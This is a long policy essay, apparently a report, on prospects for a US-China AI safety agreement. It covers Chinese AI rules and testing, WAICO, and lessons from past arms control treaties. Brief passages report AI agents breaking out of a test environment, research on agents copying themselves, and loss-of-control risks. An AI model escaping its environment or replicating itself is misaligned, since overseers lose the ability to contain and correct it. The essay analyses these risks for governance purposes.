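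WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Its three priorities are to build up members' AI skills, match AI suppliers with customers, and support the UN's work, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) from SESEC, the office of Europe's standards expert in China. None involves testing or limiting dangerous models, so WAICO looks more like an aid and trade body than a future inspector. At the conference, Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 of those countries.

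In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees WAICO as a way to get poorer countries to adopt Chinese AI. The US programme for exporting the American AI stack has much the same purpose. Schaefer adds that China's earlier attempts to found technology organizations have not been especially successful.

Beijing seems to prefer these wider forums, but it also agreed to talk to Washington alone. At first China gave the idea "a cold shoulder" because of the export controls, a former Biden official recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* It changed its mind after realising that other countries expected the two powers to lead, and that talking had little downside. The talks also offered some prestige. After the Beijing summit, a Foreign Ministry spokesman referred to China and the United States as two major AI powers,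 according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

A binding agreement with the US would be more awkward for Beijing than a dialogue. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, has warned the Security Council about safety measures that deny countries technology, and it might see a two-country pact as creating one of the exclusive groups that China condemns. Beijing would probably want to present any pact to the UN as a first step towards rules for everyone.

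### What Xi means by control

Xi said in Shanghai in July, at the White House in September and in Shenzhen in November that AI should stay under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took the White House remark as a sign that he was somewhat open to setting boundaries. But China's 2023 initiative already contained almost the same phrase, so the repetition is weak evidence that he has become more worried.

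In his July speech, he called for constant improvement in measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, told DigiChina that this was his first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI. She was less sure what he meant, because "control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

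Translation adds to the difficulty because Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. An American who proposes talks on AI *anquan* may be thinking of engineered pathogens, while a Chinese official may also be thinking of hackers, leaked data and banned political content. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, warns that parts of the state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A binding text could avoid much of this confusion by listing the dangers it covers.

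### Rules for Chinese developers

China requires more of a company before it launches a public chatbot than American federal law does. If the service could influence public opinion, rules from 2022 and 2023 require the company to register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and complete a security assessment.

The main technical standard for these assessments requires the company to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Testers put a sample of the questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should refuse. The list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of personal rights. The list also includes the promotion of terrorism,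 but a company can pass without measuring whether its model gives practical help with a pathogen.

The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company only develops or uses internally. If a Chinese company's agents broke out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did, the assessment would probably have made no difference, because the company need not have completed it yet. The rules also don't clearly cover model weights that a Chinese company posts for people abroad to download. This gap is serious because open-weight models are the Chinese products that worry American officials most.

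In July 2026 China brought in rules for AI services that imitate human companions. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that Article 14 forbids companies to offer minors virtual partners or family members. Regulators dropped other draft requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. The rules may protect children from unhealthy attachments, but they have almost nothing to do with weapons or loss of control over AI.

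China's work on catastrophic AI risks is mostly advisory. The internet regulator works through a standards committee, TC260, which publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework and updates it about once a year, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The third version came out in September 2026, and the regulator flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biology as risks the same month, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The framework is guidance, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law. China also added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but the clause created no new legal requirements, and a standard on emergency response only briefly mentions frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

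Schaefer expects China to adopt stricter rules soon, with more testing of models' capabilities before release. If she is right, China could require tests for bioweapons risk before US federal law does.

### What the companies publish

*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any of their releases during one year. The other five may have tested their models without publishing the results, but a developer could apparently count among the first five after publishing results for a single model. American companies publish more partly because California law requires it.

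In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to China's DeepSeek, but also to xAI in the United States and Mistral in Europe.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary commitments similar to those developers worldwide had made at a summit in Seoul. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was missing from a second round the following July. The commitments aren't binding, legally or in practice, because companies can drop out without penalty.

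The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the state think tank behind the first round, also runs safety tests. Its benchmark included topics such as a model's "appeal for power", but a May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that CAICT later ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. In 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests and planned to publish the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Publishing them would help outsiders, but a company with a dangerous model could choose not to register.

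### Arms control as a struggle

Sceptics think Beijing has other reasons for talking. McGuire, who worked on Russian arms control before China, writes that leading Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI capabilities the same way. De la Bruyère and Picarsic, who also think Beijing wants American technology, predicted in Force Distance Times that China would sign agreements that hold back American companies, break those agreements, and then demand more concessions in return for complying.

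Chinese official writing gives McGuire some support. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. The Chinese government, which exploded its first bomb the next year, denounced their treaty as an attempt to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly". Its language is milder today, but in a November 2025 white paper on arms control it still held that the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals must make deep cuts first. By that reasoning, the country that is ahead in AI should also restrain itself first.

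The word "struggle" is weaker evidence than McGuire suggests. The Communist Party uses it for many kinds of effort, including its campaign against corruption, and a diplomat who regards negotiations as a struggle can still sign an agreement that serves his country. McGuire also does not name the strategists he has in mind.

China has also signed an arms control treaty that favoured countries ahead of it. When it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it had carried out 45 nuclear tests, while the United States had carried out more than 1,000 and had far more data. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston has argued that Chinese leaders signed largely to avoid being blamed for blocking a treaty most of the world supported. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it, so the case is weaker evidence that China would accept legally binding limits than that it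 would sign an agreement.

Autonomous weapons are a closer comparison with AI. In 2018 Chinese diplomats told a UN meeting in Geneva that China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. China also defined these weapons narrowly, counting only those that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started. Few armies would want such a weapon. China was therefore willing to negotiate a binding rule, but one that would have restricted it very little.

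The prediction that Beijing mainly wants technology is partly right. Roytburg reported that loosening US chip export controls was one of Xi's main requests in September. But Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 show that it does not want American chips under all conditions.

### Who is worried in China

More Chinese researchers are studying the dangers that concern their Western colleagues. Concordia AI found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to Thorbecke. Researchers have measured the risk that AI agents copy themselves and looked for ways to make models unlearn harmful information.

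Senior Chinese officials took longer than the country's scientists to say much about the dangers of frontier AI. At the World Internet Conference in November 2025, the official summaries of the main sessions did not address AI safety, and Concordia AI concluded that experts rather than top leaders were driving the discussion of frontier risks. Eight months later, Xi himself raised the risk of losing control of AI. Chinese scientists can't easily contradict their government in public, so it matters that many of them gave these warnings before he did.

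Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina she thinks Chinese officials considered the dangers distant while Chinese models were far behind, and take them more seriously now that the models are approaching the frontier. This is nearly the opposite of McGuire's theory that China will care about limits only once it is much further behind. If Lu is right, a wider American lead could make Beijing less interested in safety. She acknowledges that the change in attitude may be opportunistic, because China also needs to reassure foreign customers about its models.

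The evidence that China is concerned about AI safety still consists mostly of speeches, papers and guidance. Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that, in the models it monitors, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated.

Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes how Chinese experts reacted when the two governments agreed in May to hold talks. State media were more guarded. Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026) reports that a commentary in People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, welcomed cooperation but attached conditions. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. In July, Xi Jinping opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI.

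### What Beijing might sign

These positions give a fairly good idea of which commitments China could accept:

| Commitment | China's position so far | Likely main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of AI incidents | Accepted in September 2026; its 2025 plan already proposed sharing information on risks | Admitting that a Chinese system caused harm |
| Keep AI-designed weapons from terrorists | Supported since 2023 | Few, until it requires action against Chinese companies |
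| Keep humans in control of weapons | Accepted for nuclear weapons; general statements on the rest | Any definition that covers weapons it plans to build |
| Test models before release | Supports testing and mutual recognition of results | Tests that only the United States designs or marks |
| Limit training | No known official reply | Staying behind |

Testing is the most promising of the commitments that would change what companies do. Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety, has called for countries to recognise one another's test results, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Under such a system, a Chinese laboratory would run the bioweapons test and American regulators would accept its certificate, which would help Chinese companies sell abroad. Beijing therefore has a commercial reason to sign, much as MacCarthy argued. Washington would need a way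 to check that the laboratory had run the test honestly.

A duty to withhold models that fail would be harder for Beijing to accept. Xi recommitted China to open source in July, and free Chinese models win users and influence in countries that can't afford American ones. But by October 2026 Beijing had introduced its own AI export controls, though Concordia AI did not think they would end open-weight releases. A government that restricts exports to protect its technology could also withhold a single model if it believed that model was dangerous.

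China has clearly rejected rules that a small group of countries writes for everyone else, and it does not accept safety as a justification for export controls. It declined to join the 2024 blueprint on military AI, although it had endorsed a more general call for responsible use in 2023.

The United States has never formally offered to limit training, so China has not had to respond to such an offer. China would probably refuse any limit that let American companies keep models stronger than it could legally train. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow this, but its equal veto and chip sales would give China much of the equality and technology Chinese officials have asked for since 2023.

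## What past arms control agreements show

China would probably refuse an AI limit that kept it permanently behind. Japan accepted such a limit on its navy in 1922, when it agreed by treaty to a battle fleet three fifths the size of America's, but twelve years later it gave notice that it would leave because the terms were unequal. The R Street Institute cites that treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as warnings against signing any agreement on AI. Supporters of an agreement point to Cold War deals between Washington and Moscow, several of which are still in force.

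### The Washington Naval Treaty

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning bigger battle fleets than they wanted to pay for. With France and Italy, they signed a treaty that capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers. Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) gives the limits:

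| Tons | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited capital ships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns and, with a few exceptions, banned starting new ones for ten years. It did not limit the number of smaller warships each country could build, but none could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns above 8 inches. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to add bases or fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) counts 66 capital ships that the three countries scrapped or cancelled.

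Britain and Japan signed largely because they expected to lose a naval race with the United States. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's chief delegate, said of competing with the Americans that "we are simply not up to it". In return for accepting the lower ratio, he demanded the freeze on island bases, according to a U.S. Naval Institute history. Without those bases, an American fleet that crossed the Pacific would arrive weaker.

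The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspections. Governments told each other the size of each replacement ship and when they began building it, and naval attachés at the embassies watched for anything unreported. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) judged that the parties had honoured the treaty. That is a little generous, because several Japanese and Italian cruisers were well over the 10,000-ton limit. Attachés could count the ships in a harbour but couldn't measure their tonnage. AI has nothing as simple as tonnage, as the R Street Institute points out, but governments could misreport tonnage too.

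The attachés could not visit Japan's Pacific islands, and American officers came to believe that Japan was secretly fortifying them. The 1968 study found nothing in Japanese records to support this, but the suspicion helped persuade American officials that Japan would break any treaty. Such distrust can develop when an honest party has no way to prove that it is complying.

Competition moved to the ships that the treaty had left unlimited in number. Costlow (2022) writes in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that Japan led the world in heavy cruisers and meant them to substitute for battleships. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, partly closed this loophole. Japan accepted 60 percent of the American level in heavy cruisers and about 70 percent in smaller warships overall, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi needed the emperor's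 help to get the treaty past the navy. Weeks after it won final approval, a gunman shot him, and he later died of the wound.

Japan gave notice of withdrawal on 29 December 1934, and its ambassador, Saito, explained that it wanted an end to the ratio system (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). The same day, Hull (1934) pointed out in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* that the naval limits would stay in force until the end of 1936. They then ended for all five countries at once. These dates don't support the R Street Institute's claim that Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without limits while its former partners were still constrained. Japan did not start building the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the old size limit, until November 1937, although its designers had begun work years earlier. The United States, Britain and France signed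 a looser treaty in 1936, but it had an escape clause in case a country outside the treaty built too much.

It is harder to say whether the treaty favoured Japan. Costlow quotes Katō telling colleagues that it was "to our advantage to keep them tied down", meaning the Americans and the British. The island freeze certainly helped Japan. But the United States did not build up to the treaty's limits, so for much of the period Congress held the navy back more than the treaty did. Costlow thinks the treaty was partly to blame, because Congress didn't want to pay for ships that the next agreement might scrap. That is plausible, though an isolationist Congress had been trying to cut the naval budget before the conference met. Without a treaty, the United States might have given up many of the same ships without getting anything from Japan in return.

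The treaty also held back Japan, whose navy had wanted 16 new capital ships. When Japan accepted the ratio, one of its admirals wept and swore revenge on America, which suggests that the treaty did not favour Japan.

The two-year notice period gave the United States time to rearm, and historians disagree about how well it used that time. Maurer and Maurer describe Franklin Roosevelt as slow to compete, but the U.S. Naval Institute's history notes that Congress had approved more than 100 ships at his urging before Japan gave notice. Japan attacked in 1941 partly because its leaders expected the American navy to overtake theirs within about a year.

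A similar three-fifths ratio for AI would be generous to China. China has about a fifth of America's computing capacity, according to figures in the Korea Times, so it could triple its computing power while the United States added none. Beijing might well accept that, but Washington has much less reason to offer such a ratio now than in 1921, when Congress already wanted to stop building warships.

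### The Biological Weapons Convention

A British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention would have banned research as well as weapons, and provided for on-site checks, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). A country that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

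Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 institutes and factories eventually worked on the programme under civilian cover, alongside five military sites. Much of the civilian part belonged to Biopreparat, which claimed to be a pharmaceutical organisation.

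The countries obeying the Biological Weapons Convention had warnings that the Soviet Union might be violating it, although the R Street Institute writes that they "never saw the defection coming". In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and the following year the United States publicly questioned whether the Soviet Union was complying. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and nobody could make it open the plant. Western governments got much better evidence in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain.

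In May 1990 the United States and Britain formally protested. Biopreparat helped write the reply, and one of its officials, Kanatjan Alibekov, took it to Deputy Foreign Minister Viktor Karpov. According to the University of Maryland (2013), Karpov told Alibekov he knew that "none of what is written here is true".

American deception may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the United States had never stopped its biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Washington spread false hints in the late 1960s that it had a secret programme. If an American agency bluffed about having a secret AI model, it could have a similar effect on Beijing.

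The United States gave up less under the Biological Weapons Convention than the R Street Institute suggests, because President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969 and the country would have stopped with or without a treaty. It did lose the chance to learn whether the Soviet Union had stopped too.

Inspections would have helped, but they have limits. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors watched Russia destroy almost 40,000 tonnes of declared weapons by 2017. Yet Russia appears to have kept a nerve agent it never declared, and Britain accused it of using the agent to poison a former spy in Salisbury in 2018. Inspecting for biological weapons is even harder, because the same equipment can grow a vaccine or a weapon. When American and British experts visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, their hosts offered peaceful explanations for equipment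 that looked suspicious.

In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection scheme for the Biological Weapons Convention. It argued that inspectors wouldn't catch countries that cheated and might expose companies' secrets. McBride and Thierer make similar arguments about AI. A working group of member states is still discussing compliance and verification, according to CBW Events. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, reported that the group held its ninth session in August.

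The Soviet case is therefore strong evidence against relying on a government's unverified promise to give up something it values and can hide. This applies to secret training runs but not to published open-weight models.

### Before and after the Cuban Missile Crisis

McGuire writes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiations produced "zero substantive results" until the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, but that within nine months the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a limited ban on nuclear tests. He thinks the crisis taught their leaders a sense of responsibility that China's leaders have had no similar reason to learn.

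The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 complicates McGuire's argument. The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries banned military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and gave one another the right to inspect any station at any time. McGuire could answer that the negotiations were not about American and Soviet nuclear forces, and that neither country had weapons in Antarctica to give up. Both points are fair, but the Soviet Union still accepted on-site inspection three years before the Cuban missile crisis, though in a place where it had few secrets.

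The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while their diplomats negotiated a permanent ban. The pause lasted almost three years, but no signed agreement required it. President Eisenhower announced at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, and in 1961 the Soviet Union resumed within about two days of announcing that it would. Japan, by contrast, had to give two years' notice before leaving the naval treaty it had signed. A pause in AI training that rested only on parallel announcements could end as suddenly as the Soviet pause did.

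McGuire is right about signed agreements on the two countries' own nuclear activities, but wrong if he means that the countries could not restrain themselves before a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline, because messages had taken hours to arrive and Nikita Khrushchev had broadcast his final offer over the radio to save time. The crisis explains less about the test ban, which the two sides had been negotiating since 1958 because of public fear of radioactive fallout.

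A scare doesn't always lead to arms control. In 1969, after fighting on the Soviet border, Chinese leaders left Beijing because they feared a nuclear attack. China went on building its own nuclear force and improved its relations with the United States, but it signed no arms control agreement with Moscow.

### The hotline and the test ban

The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, staffed day and night by operators who exchanged regular test messages. In 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty. Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft it was sending were only going to help the ship. The hotline agreement did not define an emergency. The planned AI incident channel could therefore be useful before anyone agrees on what an incident is, but only if both governments want to talk.

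The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The negotiators had wanted to ban underground tests too, but they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three. The treaty therefore covered only tests that each side could detect from a distance, mostly by their fallout.

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty is still in force, and it greatly reduced fallout. It did little to slow the arms race, since the United States and the Soviet Union each tested more after 1963 than before, nearly all underground. France and China refused to sign, and China tested in the atmosphere until 1980. A rule that covered only the release of AI models could similarly let the more dangerous work continue inside companies.

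### Rules for ships at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews regularly harassed each other. In May 1967 two Soviet warships collided with the same American destroyer on consecutive days, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. In 1972 the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It forbids crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, and forbids pilots to perform stunts over them.

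The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement did not require either country to give up any ships. Captains could see whether the other side was following the rules, and naval officers from both countries met every year to review complaints in private. Dangerous encounters became less common, although in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea after Moscow accused them of entering its waters. The agreement could prevent accidents, but it could not stop a confrontation that one government had ordered.

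Something similar might work for AI agents. The two governments could agree, for example, that agents operating on foreign networks must identify themselves and stay away from hospitals and power grids, and engineers could meet each year to review incidents. Unlike a ship, though, an agent can hide which country it came from.

### Counting missiles from space

In May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements on strategic weapons. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, allowed each country only a few defences against such missiles. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States, and neither side expected to win an arms race at a price it was willing to pay.

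The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other mainly with satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide weapons from them. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside each missile, so the agreements limited launchers rather than warheads. The United States then put three warheads on each of 550 missiles, and the Soviet Union soon put multiple warheads on its missiles too. As with the cruisers, competition moved to what the agreements didn't limit. If an AI agreement limited the number of data centres because satellites can see them, companies could respond by putting better chips inside.

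Satellites also revealed a violation in 1983, when the Americans spotted a huge radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to tear the radar down. The United States could wait six years because the radar mattered little militarily, but a forbidden AI model that improved every few months would have to be dealt with sooner.

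The freeze on launchers expired in 1977, but both countries kept observing it for some years. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States left after giving six months' notice.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. It abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and could stay outside one factory in each country for up to 13 years. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, made a permitted missile that closely resembled a banned one, so American inspectors had to examine what left the factory.

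People who want to put pressure on China can cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a success, but the Soviet Union agreed to it only after a change of leader. NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe in 1983 to counter Soviet ones, and the Soviet negotiators walked out. Four years later, Moscow agreed to abolish both sets of missiles. Costlow, who is sceptical of arms control, notes that Ronald Reagan's negotiating approach changed little in that time. Mikhail Gorbachev, however, had come to power in the Soviet Union. Pressure may have made the deal more attractive to him, but it hadn't been enough to persuade the leaders before him.

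The right to inspect under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty expired in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. It is unclear whether continued inspections would have prevented this breakdown, since the inspectors at Votkinsk had been watching for a different kind of missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was building many missiles of the banned type. A two-country treaty on AI could similarly last only until a third country became a serious threat.

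### How the agreements compare

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | Main reason to sign | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Battleships, aircraft carriers, Pacific bases | Notices and naval attachés | Cost; fear of losing a race | Expired in 1936 after Japan gave notice |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Military use of Antarctica | Inspection at any time | Keeping rivalry out of an empty continent | In force |
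| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing | Test messages | Slow messages during the Cuban crisis | In use |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests above ground and under water | Detection from a distance | Fear of fallout | In force; testing moved underground |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A whole class of weapons | No inspections | Weapons of doubtful military use, to the Americans | In force; the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale |
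| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Dangerous manoeuvres | Crews on the spot; yearly meetings | Collisions | In force |
| Strategic arms accords, 1972 | Missile launchers and defences | Satellites | Rough equality; cost | Freeze expired in 1977; US left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Medium-range missiles | Inspectors on site until 2001 | New missiles in Europe; a new Soviet leader | US left in 2019 |

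Most agreements still in force required little sacrifice from the countries that signed them. The agreements that required both sides to give up weapons they valued have ended, but the INF Treaty was in force for 31 years and the ABM Treaty for nearly 30. An AI agreement that lasted half as long would cover the whole period that most people in this debate worry about.

The 1968 study found no clear link between inspections and compliance in the treaties signed between the world wars. The strictest inspections were those the Allies imposed on Germany after the First World War, and Germany broke the rules constantly. That doesn't show that inspections are useless, because inspectors usually go where someone already expects cheating. The study concluded that countries mostly kept terms they had negotiated and broke terms that others had forced on them. That is a reason to worry about McGuire's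 plan, because a China with what he calls "little leverage" might see an AI agreement as something the Americans had forced on it.

Maurer and Maurer draw nearly the opposite lesson from the Washington treaty, that rivals agree to limits when they fear American power. The two findings are compatible, since Katō feared American shipyards but also secured the island freeze. Pressure seems to work best when the weaker side also gets something it can defend at home, though even then Hamaguchi was killed over the next treaty.

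### What is different about AI

Arms control usually saved money. Japan's prime minister told parliament that the Washington treaty would leave "a little surplus for the future", and finance ministers in all three countries were glad to stop funding battleships, which brought in no revenue. Frontier models bring in billions of dollars, and many people hope they will produce new medicines. Finance ministries would therefore oppose an agreement that limited training. One of them, the US Treasury, leads the American side of the talks.

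Governments also owned the weapons that these treaties covered. Reagan could give up missiles because his government was their only customer. OpenAI and Anthropic have millions of customers and hold most of the expertise, which makes an agreement harder to carry out, though not impossible. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors were stationed at a privately owned American factory, the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah. Chemical companies also accept international inspectors, under rules that let the companies protect trade secrets. Inspections are riskier for an AI company, because anyone who obtained a model's weights could copy the whole product in hours.

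The speed of technological change is a more serious problem. The 1922 naval treaty provided for a conference after eight years to review new technology. It capped aircraft carriers but classed the existing ones as experimental, and in 1941 planes from Japanese carriers sank American battleships at Pearl Harbor. Negotiating the 1972 missile accords took two and a half years, almost four times as long as the gap CAISI measured between DeepSeek and the best American models. Numerical limits on AI would be out of date before the two sides finished negotiating them. The 1972 accords did set up a permanent commission that could settle technical questions between summits. An AI agreement would need a similar body with the power to update tests and definitions within weeks.

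It is also much harder to verify that software has been destroyed than that a battleship has. Under the Washington treaty, a country had to sink a surplus ship, break it up or turn it into a target, and the other signatories could see that it was gone. INF inspectors watched crews burn, crush and blow up missiles. If a company deleted a dangerous model in front of Chinese inspectors, the inspectors could not know whether it had kept a copy. A treaty that eliminated AI models would therefore be close to worthless. A treaty that limited chips or data centres, as Scher and colleagues propose, would give inspectors something physical to count.

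Limiting the hardware would still not give either side much warning if the other left. Japan needed four years to build the Yamato after the naval limits expired, so in 1936 a rival could respond to a broken agreement by starting to build. A country that abandoned a pause in AI training could be training again within days, as OpenAI was in October. Its rival would have to be ready beforehand, which means keeping much of the capacity that the agreement was supposed to make unnecessary.

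## How the United States and China have kept earlier promises to each other

How much each country must prepare for the other to walk away depends partly on how well both have kept their promises. Senator Blumenthal doubted that China was a trustworthy partner, and Chinese officials express similar doubts about the United States. Over the past few decades the two governments have made each other promises about hacking, trade, military encounters and Taiwan, and each has disappointed the other at least once.

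### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a competitive advantage. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), they also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline for problems with those requests. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a similar promise in its *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). The commitment was political, and neither document set a penalty for breaking it. CSIS's *Moving Forward with the Obama-Xi Cybersecurity Agreement* predicted some backsliding and said the American response to it would determine what counted as compliance.

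The promise did not cover ordinary spying. Chinese hackers could steal an American company's navigation software for the air force without breaking it, but passing the same software to a Chinese manufacturer to help it compete would be a violation. An investigator who sees the files leave the network can't tell how they will be used. The word "knowingly" also allowed a government to claim that it did not know what its contractors were doing. The promise required little change from the United States, since Obama said at the time that the country did not hack for commercial gain, according to a transcript from the USC U.S.-China Institute.

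The best public data come from FireEye, an American security company that tracked 72 groups it believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives the company's monthly figures, which fell from more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its pledge. A senior American official was not yet ready to say so, according to NDTV.

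The decline is hard to credit to the agreement because it began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi made the deal. The Cipher Brief concluded that China had agreed to stop operations it no longer wanted.

American pressure may have started the decline. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies. Shortly before the 2015 summit, the press reported that the United States was preparing sanctions, and China quickly sent a senior Party official to negotiate. One security expert told PBS, "The thing that got the Chinese to the table is the threat of sanctions."

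Xi also had his own reasons. He was bringing military hackers under central control, and some experts told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that he wanted to stop officers from using state hacking to enrich themselves. Segal, in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, and FireEye gave weight to both explanations.

If American pressure alone caused the decline, Chinese hackers should have spared American companies and carried on elsewhere. FireEye found an overall decline across the United States and 25 other countries, which seems to favour Xi's reforms as the cause. But American victims made up about 70 percent of the cases, so the total could have dropped steeply even if nothing changed anywhere else. Segal also cited figures from Kaspersky, another security company, showing that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven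 months of 2016, so some hackers may just have changed targets.

Other break-ins may have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the ones it saw, mostly through its own customers. The Observer Research Foundation noted that some security firms saw attacks shift from China's army to hackers tied to the Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence service.

In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men with working alongside that ministry to break into companies that store and manage other businesses' data. The men allegedly reached those companies' clients in at least a dozen countries. Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that this activity violated the 2015 commitment. No court has tested the charges, and part of the alleged campaign predated the promise. Eight months earlier, CNAS's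 *Careful what you wish for* (2018) had found fairly little evidence of intrusions that clearly broke the agreement, partly because its terms were so loose. China probably returned to commercial theft, but the 2015 wording makes that hard to prove.

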